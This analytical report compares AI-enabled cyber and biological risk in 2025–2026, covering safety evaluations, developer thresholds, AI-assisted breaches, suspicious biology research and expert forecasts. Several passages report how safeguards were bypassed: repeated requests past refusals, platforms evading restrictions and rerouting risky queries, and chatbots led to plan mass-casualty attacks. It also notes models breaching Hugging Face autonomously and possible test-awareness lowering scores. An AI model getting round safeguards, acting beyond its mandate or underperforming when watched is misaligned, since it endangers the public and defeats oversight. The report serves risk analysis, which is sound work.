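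Free copying helps defenders too, since a software company can write one fix and send it to every customer, but the fix protects only those who install it. Suppose defenders find a flaw as soon as the best model can, and attackers find it four months later. If users fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about 6% are still exposed when attackers find the flaw. If fixing half takes three months, about 40% are still exposed. Following the NCSC's advice to fix flaws within hours, and to take offline any internet-facing system that nobody can update or monitor, would reduce that share.

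Attackers have a different advantage, because they may need only one way in. If a company has 10 serious weaknesses and a 95% chance of closing each one, and the chances are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one stays open. A good security team can reduce the damage by detecting the intruder after the break-in, but AISI's ranges leave that out.

The public evidence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. AISI has tested models' attacks on networks that no human or AI was defending, and it plans to add active defences. Until it does, its results show how quickly attackers' tools are improving but not how quickly the overall risk is growing. Defence is still a better reason to doubt the risk from cyber than the risk from biology, because a software company can distribute a fix in hours but nobody can make and distribute a vaccine that fast.

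### Harm that victims can repair

Most cyber damage is also easier to undo than a death. Maersk, for example, recovered from NotPetya. The NCSC advises organisations to keep tested backups and plan how to isolate and restore their systems, which can limit a potential disaster to an expensive interruption. But some harm is permanent, because nobody can take back stolen secrets, and restoring a hospital's computers doesn't undo the harm patients suffered during the outage.

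A cyberattack would usually have to affect something physical to kill many people directly. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems that came before the industrial ones, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is more worrying, but the range had no active defenders. A simulated success also can't show how many people a real attack would hurt or how soon operators would regain control.

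A model's success on a company network is therefore better evidence for forecasts of financial losses than for forecasts of deaths. To kill a million people, an attack would probably have to disable something essential that people couldn't repair or replace in time.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The companies' safeguards also delay some attackers, but only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the delay by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model of similar ability.

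GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

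The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. That lag is about the same as the cyber figure, but it is only a rough check because the assessment covered much more than hacking.

When the best models improve quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader has a time horizon a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind has one about a third as long.

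Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 32-step range, so an attacker could not replace an expensive model with a cheap one for every job. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards were hardly an obstacle to AISI's testers, who got past its few refusals by repeating their requests.

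Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills like GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027, assuming a lag of four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put them between January and March 2027. The date could easily be later, because AISI measured the lag against models released before the large jumps of April 2026 and warns that open-weight models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Once a developer releases such a model, it can't withdraw downloaded copies or monitor how people use them.

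## How developers and governments ranked the domains in 2025 and 2026

Developers usually add safeguards when they decide that a model has reached a threshold, so the dates of those decisions show which hazard each company thought it had to deal with first. Anthropic put biology first in 2023, and in 2025 the first thresholds that it and OpenAI applied were for biology and chemistry. By November 2026, OpenAI had placed several models at its highest level for cyber but none at its highest level for biology.

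### Thresholds by date

The table lists the main decisions from May 2025 to November 2026. A dash means no new decision in that domain.

| Date | Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Lower threshold, as a precaution | No threshold |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | Early-warning alert |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | – |
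| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory: models from several developers | Warning level possible for most models | No model at the warning level |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning alert (all CBRN) | – |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro | Below the threshold (all CBRN) | – |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | – | High, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | High | High |
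| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Lower threshold reached, upper not | No threshold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | – | Critical |
| September 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower threshold reached, upper not | – |
| October 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind-6 | High | Critical |
| November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | – | Critical |
| November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | Critical |
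| 2026 | Meta: Code World Model | No risk beyond that of existing models | No risk beyond that of existing models |

OpenAI's record is the most useful for judging order because it covers both domains at more than one level. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, announced the High rating for biology and chemistry. Cyber reached High nearly seven months later and Critical about seven months after that. Biology and chemistry were still at High in the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, 16 months after the first declaration.

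Google DeepMind's alerts came in the opposite order in 2025, with cyber about two months before CBRN. But an alert only means that a later model might soon reach the threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind still judged Gemini 3 Pro below its CBRN threshold that November. The order of the alerts may reflect where the company set them more than it reflects the hazards.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory ranked biology ahead of cyber. Its 2025 risk report applied one scheme to models from several companies, with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the one for biology and chemistry. The comparison is cleaner because one laboratory assessed every model, though the report predates the large cyber gains of 2026. Meta's report on its Code World Model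 also covers several domains but does not rank them, because Meta found no added risk in any of them.

The Critical ratings since October add little evidence about the order of the domains. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), so its cyber rating repeats Astra's. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High, which fits the pattern in OpenAI's other models.

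### What each level requires

These dates don't give a clear order because the levels mean different things in different domains. A shortened version of the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected shows the differences.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices | The tools of 2021 | Meaningfully help create known threats |
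| Anthropic lower, biology and chemistry | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Significantly help make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | People with low to medium resources | Not stated | Add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | A world without generative AI | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
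| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Nothing | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Not stated | Nothing | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the user by skill, and Google DeepMind by resources. A group like Aum, which had plenty of money but little skill with bacteria, fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording better.

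The baselines also differ. OpenAI's biological level counts all improvement since 2021, including what earlier models could already do. Its cyber levels have no baseline, so a model could reach High even if criminals already had equally good tools. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires added harm.

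In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Two companies with thresholds this vague could make different declarations from identical test results.

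At the upper level, researchers can demonstrate danger safely more easily in cyber than in the other domains, because they can test a model's abilities on real software and then report the flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says GPT-6 Astra reached Critical because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, CNA reports.

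Nobody can do the same in biology. OpenAI's Critical level there covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and no responsible laboratory would build such a threat to test the model's advice. Testers have to rely on substitutes, such as asking the model to predict how a protein will function, a test in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found that no published evaluation had turned this level into something measurable, but the GPT-6.2 card from that November has a section of tests for it. Even if the two hazards had advanced at the same speed, OpenAI could probably have declared Critical for cyber first.

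Anthropic's upper biological threshold refers to significant help for threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave such help if the wording was read literally. Anthropic rejected that reading because it did not match the risks its policy focuses on, and said it would probably revise the wording. On the literal reading, biology reached an upper threshold at least four months before OpenAI declared Critical for cyber, which would reverse the order in the table.

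Anthropic has a reasonable case, because "significant help" could cover finding a scientific paper faster, which doesn't make a pandemic much more likely. But if a company can set aside the literal meaning of a threshold when a model reaches it, outsiders can't learn much from an announcement that the threshold still stands. Anthropic also wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold.

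### Thresholds that don't exist

Anthropic had no cyber threshold as of July 2026, so it could not declare that a model had reached one. In an earlier version of its policy, the company said that sophisticated cyber attacks could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling the question, according to Anterola and colleagues. Google DeepMind has one level for cyber and one for CBRN, and has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Cyber's lead at the upper level therefore depends on one company's decisions.

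Anthropic still restricts help with hacking, so the absence of a threshold does not indicate that it considers the hazard unimportant. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that when Anthropic's Fable model detects a cybersecurity query, it passes the query to a less capable model. Anthropic also keeps data on Fable queries for 30 days to detect misuse.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyber. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack even once within a budget of 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would both have met this threshold in April 2026.

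The rule would need a fixed number of attempts, because a model with a 1% chance of finishing on each attempt would succeed at least once in about 10% of tests with 10 attempts and about 63% of tests with 100. Even so, the rule is much clearer than "severe scale", and an outside auditor could apply it to any company's model.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. Most tests cover planning and parts of the scientific work, but there are no agreed tests of AI for the later steps of an attack, which could have the worst consequences. Applying a common standard would therefore produce a date for cyber but not for biology. Cyber is easier to measure, but that is weak evidence that the biological danger is further off.

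### Precaution and hidden ability

The 2025 declarations for biology show only that it was the first domain in which Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out serious danger. A company can lose the ability to rule it out because its model has improved, or because the model now beats the tests that used to provide reassurance. OpenAI's first High rating for cyber was also a precaution, but its later cyber ratings rested on stronger evidence. Anterola and colleagues think GPT-5.5's test results clearly met the High standard. OpenAI at first said only that Astra might reach the Critical level, then collected more evidence before declaring that it had.

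By October 2026 OpenAI also had better evidence for its High rating in biology. After an adjustment for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed OpenAI's indicative scores for High in three of four evaluations, Infobae reports. One of them, which OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, tested knowledge related to biological risk. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%.

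When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, GPT-Rosalind-6's score rose from 78.3% to 85.0%, passing the company's 80% mark for High. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% without this adjustment. Since the two models have the same parameters, the 15-point gap between their unadjusted scores mostly reflects different limits on what they will answer.

That figure is probably a little too high, because the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. If refusals explain the whole 6.7-point difference, and the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, its score would be about 84%, still above the mark. But OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, which a knowledge test doesn't measure. OpenAI also says these tests don't fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

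Scores can also be too low if a model recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for a High rating in biology and rose slightly overall on those for a Critical rating. The blogger doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident.

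SecureBio tested the same model and found mixed changes in biology but no clear jump in ability. Refusals alone are unlikely to explain this, because one of the variants it tested had no biological safeguards. In cyber, however, GPT-6.2 Astra defeated AISI's hardest range much faster than GPT-6 Astra had. Unless the model was hiding considerable biological ability, cyber's lead was still growing in late 2026.

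A Critical rating doesn't keep a model off the market, because it describes what the model can do before the company adds safeguards. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. Less than two weeks later it began selling GPT-6.2 to the public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes the two models' capabilities as comparable and concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. That assumption is prudent for a bank, but attackers have the same tools only if they can get round the limits OpenAI set on how far its public models help with cyber tasks.

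Anterola and colleagues calculated in June 2026 that public access to the most advanced models, even with strong safeguards, added more expected cyber harm than the level they proposed as acceptable. Only internal use clearly stayed below that level. They had no measurements of how well the safeguards work, so they used their own estimates.

### What governments put first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Cyber attacks and biological weapons both fall under misuse, so this scheme doesn't rank one above the other. The report does distinguish harm AI is already causing from risks that have not yet materialised.

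The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also covers both CBRN risks and cyber offence. They are two of the four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code still set their own thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, they must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets the code's criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine may give companies another reason to keep their thresholds vague.

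The US Commerce Department announced in June 2025 that CAISI would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list isn't a ranking, and it leaves out nuclear weapons, perhaps because the NNSA already ran classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

British agencies have been more specific. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This forecast is about what attackers will do, so it is compatible with OpenAI's claim that a model could already find unknown flaws in well-protected systems in September 2026. Engadget reports that after GPT-6.2 Astra defeated AISI's hardest range, the NCSC called its performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability"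 and advised companies to treat analyses of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. But the NCSC's job is cyber defence, so its warnings do not imply that biology matters less.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, came closest to an official ranking. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said that AI was "already supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders" and that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. McCallum described AI's effect on bioweapons as "not yet realised", but called it "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

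McCallum therefore placed cyber hazards earlier than biological ones, although he considered the biological ones more important. Some coverage, such as NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, reports bioweapons as his greatest concern about AI misuse without mentioning that he said the danger had not yet been realised.

Answering questions, McCallum said that many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had found them hard to get. If safeguards failed, AI could give unsophisticated people dangerous knowledge, which is the risk the companies' lower thresholds address. He saw a separate risk that AI could generate new pathogens, which is closer to the upper thresholds.

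One reason to take McCallum's ranking seriously is that MI5 has intelligence that companies lack, but outsiders can't examine the evidence behind it. In 2026 MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on AISI and other agencies. McCallum said its assessments would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

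## Attacks and incidents recorded by late 2026

The public record so far supports McCallum's order. By November 2026, attackers using AI had stolen data from governments and companies in several countries. There was apparently no confirmed case of AI helping someone attack people with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The known cases outside cyber mostly involve suspicious research, alleged private poisonings and ordinary bombs.

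### Break-ins that AI helped to carry out

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign linked to China. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) says that the attackers used Claude to automate large parts of the campaign. They targeted government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of organisations.

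The next campaign did more visible damage, compromising some 400 million records at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, including tax, patient and electoral records. That is about three records per person in Mexico, so many people probably appear more than once. The security company Check Point reported that the attacker gave tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and left them to work out the steps, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

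Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of them.

| Attackers | What Claude contributed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Teams of AI agents looked for targets and software flaws, sometimes while the operators were away | About 50 organisations targeted; data on students and citizens stolen |
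| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | In one breach, nearly all the work | Data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company stolen |
| Suspected Russian state spies | Help at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records stolen |
| One French-speaking activist | Help with writing attack software and managing AI agents | At least four websites compromised; about 140,000 records stolen, some showing political opinions |

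Anthropic is the source for every row, though Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026.

Anthropic describes successful break-ins at only three of the roughly 50 organisations that the Chinese-speaking group targeted. The Straits Times reports that the group's agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month, but Anthropic called those findings "possible". The group did confirm several other new flaws in its own laboratory.

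It is harder to say how much worse AI made the attacks. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI, and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. But there is no control group, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. The smaller attackers provide better evidence. Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. But one of the two undergraduates was hardly a novice. He or she had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

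None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the recorded harm came from weaker models than the ones that caused alarm in AISI's tests. Anthropic says safeguards kept attackers from using the stronger models. That is plausible, but Anthropic can only count the misuse it detected.

The known harms in these cases are stolen data, extortion and espionage. No deaths are known to have resulted. Nobody has published a total cost, so there is no way to tell whether any case passed the billion-dollar threshold in the Californian law.

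OpenAI's models acted autonomously when they breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so the breach was not deliberate misuse, as The Irish Times notes.

### Suspicious research in biology

The same Anthropic report describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists. In May 2026 the company's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. They reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and later routed sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

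A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

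Calling any of these an attack would require evidence that someone meant to hurt people and had taken a step towards doing so. Anthropic says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research that shows how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help people develop vaccines or spot a natural outbreak early. Concealment is also weak evidence of harmful intent, because scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude for any research.

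Research with a respectable purpose can still serve a weapons programme. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic therefore expects a capable programme to look harmless in any single conversation. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that state-linked researchers routinely get round its access rules, but said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

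These cases are about expert uplift, whereas the early argument for putting biology first was mostly about novices. The evidence on novices comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT* reports that, from summer 2025, hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about making or using biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI employees said a high-school biology student could have followed some of the answers. But Mediafax's *WSJ* reports that people familiar with the exchanges did not know whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbot. Hundreds of users is also very few for a service that receives about 2.5 billion requests a day.

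### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution or foiled plot in which AI helped someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon. This does not confirm that no case exists, since one could be in a local court or a secret investigation.

The closest cases to a chemical attack are alleged plans to poison one person. In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a farmer who had spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his son, and had looked up poisons including ricin. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, according to Vecherny Bishkek's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*. His lawyer says the man was writing nonsense. He was released in August with an electronic tag while investigators tried to find out whether he had made real preparations. Ricin comes from a plant, so a poisoning with it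 might count as biological rather than chemical.

In the United States, a man has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Neither case involves a weapon meant for many victims.

The lack of recorded nuclear incidents is expected because fissile material is scarce. The lack of recorded chemical attacks is only weak evidence of safety because the period is so short. Even if AI-assisted chemical attacks happened once a decade on average, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing none in two years. Anthropic's September report has sections on seven kinds of misuse, but none on chemical or nuclear weapons. The company may have found no such cases, or found some and chosen not to publish them.

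### The objection that bombs come first

Some terrorism researchers think the four-domain comparison leaves out the most likely danger. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Brobst expects AI to do most of its physical harm by making such attacks more effective, and wants developers to take conventional weapons as seriously as CBRN ones.

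His main evidence is research on Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria. According to The Irish Times, Cambridge University researchers reported in July 2026 that its militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix problems with weapons and design explosive devices. This is much closer to real violence than anything in the biology cases, because the group was already fighting. But the militants' use of chatbots doesn't establish that their attacks killed more people as a result.

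Other cases raise the same difficulty. US law enforcement described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Indian investigators allege the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket device, so it is unclear how much the chatbot added. In November 2026, a court heard that a man who had made an explosive device had received encouragement from AI. The police raid on his home led to the evacuation of 80 properties, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026).

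Evidence also emerged that month that safeguards against conventional attacks were weak. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that US federal investigators posing as members of the public got four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. This was a test, so it belongs with the evidence on capability.

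Anthropic found state-linked and freelance engineers using Claude for conventional weapons too. It describes six cases in China, Russia and Yemen, four of which involved developing or designing weapons. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The group returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so the test apparently failed. These engineers already had expertise and hardware, so Claude saved them labour more than it gave them new abilities.

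CSIS argues that terrorists would stay with familiar weapons because a failed experiment can expose a group, waste scarce money and embarrass its leaders, whereas guns and bombs are cheap and reliable. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Most groups also have supporters they don't want to kill, which makes a contagious weapon unattractive. CSIS therefore expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, and thinks many will still fail through stress, inexperience or poor organisation.

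This account describes the typical terrorist well but is less informative about the rare group that wants mass death for its own sake. CSIS accepts that nihilistic individuals and cults such as Aum are the bigger biological danger.

Brobst thinks information is more useful to an attacker. He compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, for which he counts five deaths, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Oklahoma City bombers got their knowledge from military training, manuals and a novel. If that information was available in 1995, a lack of it can't be the only reason such attacks are rare.

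The objection is strongest for forecasts of the first deadly attack involving AI. If AI made every kind of terrorist attack 10% more common, more than 80% of the extra attacks would use guns or bombs. The Oklahoma City bomb killed about eight times as many people as Aum's two sarin attacks together, so a threshold of 50 deaths doesn't rule out conventional weapons. Raising the threshold to a million deaths would exclude them, which is a reasonable defence of developers who concentrate on pandemics.

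### Who gets to see an incident

The gap in recorded incidents between cyber and the other domains partly reflects how easily they are detected. A company that loses data may receive a ransom demand or find its files for sale, and security firms have a commercial reason to investigate and publish. A failed biological project can go unnoticed by anyone outside the group, as Aum's early releases did. If half of AI-assisted intrusions were detected but only one in 20 covert biological projects, then 100 known intrusions and five known projects would imply true totals of 200 and 100. The ratio would shrink from 20 to 1 to just 2 to 1. The real detection rates are unknown, and cyber espionage can also go unnoticed for years.

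Developers also see only their own users. An earlier Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It has no data on people who used a competitor's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Good safeguards can make this problem worse, because blocked users may move to models the developer can't monitor. The platform behind the chikungunya application, for example, sent its riskiest questions elsewhere.

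The cases a company finds also depend on where it looks. Anthropic's 30-day review covered institutions linked to adversarial states, and several of its biology cases involved users in countries it doesn't serve. The same research at a university in a permitted country might not have prompted an investigation. Anthropic also says it chose its published cases because they were notable and new, so their number doesn't show how often such cases occur.

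The company largely decides whether the police or the public hear about a case. No US federal rule requires AI developers to report users who ask how to hurt or kill people, according to Mediafax. OpenAI alerted the FBI about the Brazilian farmer, but it did not tell the authorities when it banned the users who had asked about pathogens and ricin. Even in the Brazilian case, it gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, so they could not judge what the AI had contributed.

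Publicity can bias the record in the other direction, toward overstating AI's role. A chatbot makes a crime more newsworthy, so a bombing may be recorded as AI-assisted even if the bomber only asked ChatGPT one useless question.

These biases mostly affect counts of attempts and suspicious projects. They are unlikely to explain why no large biological or chemical attack has been recorded, because hundreds of sick people would be hard to miss. But investigators might take months to recognise that an outbreak was deliberate, and might never learn that the attacker had used AI.

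## What forecasters predict and how to compare their numbers

Past incidents are a poor guide to attacks of a kind that has never happened, so estimating their probability requires human judgement or a model. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". They think analysts of advanced AI face a more basic problem, which is that nobody can assign a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined. They therefore want analysts to systematically generate and refine detailed scenarios as part of estimating the risk.

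Most surveys have asked about events that their designers could already name. The answers range from less than 0.1% to 70%, mostly because the questions cover different harms and periods.

### Experts on a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming that by early 2026 a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

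Most participants didn't expect a model to do that until after 2030. The researchers then ran a separate study to set the human baseline and found that models had already passed it, according to the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had passed the baseline by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition has come true. They gave that figure for a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, so part of the increase may reflect the speed of progress in general. Experts who learned that a model had passed so early could also decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

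The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk in that world was 1.25%, slightly lower than in the world where a model does well in an exam, even though the influenza scenario ought to be more dangerous. With 46 respondents, a gap that small means little. It is safer to conclude that the experts thought several kinds of AI progress would raise the annual risk above 1%, but couldn't say which kind mattered most.

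The same experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% for a scenario in which AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass refusals and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Neither condition fully holds. Open-weight models remain available, and Amodei notes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that no US federal rule requires such screening. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

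### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to work out what a test result implies about the risk of an attack. He limited the question to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and left out anthrax and state programmes. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with each level of training
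- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the effect of operational obstacles, such as the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He puts the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI, and at about 1% if AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. He gives an attack about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so these figures imply roughly one serious attack every 130 years without the coaching and one every 20 years with it.

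In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because he assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try. He estimates that 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would attempt to make a virus each year. For science graduates, he estimates a rate of 0.03 in a million, which AI doubles to 0.06.

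Amodei suspects the opposite. He argues that someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the people who most want to kill tend to lack the discipline to learn how. AI would then give the ability to a group with more motive. The two views are compatible if biologists are less violent on average but more likely to think of a virus when they do turn violent. Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI would more than triple if he assumed that science graduates with AI were as likely to try as biologists. No survey or trial has measured how likely either group is to try.

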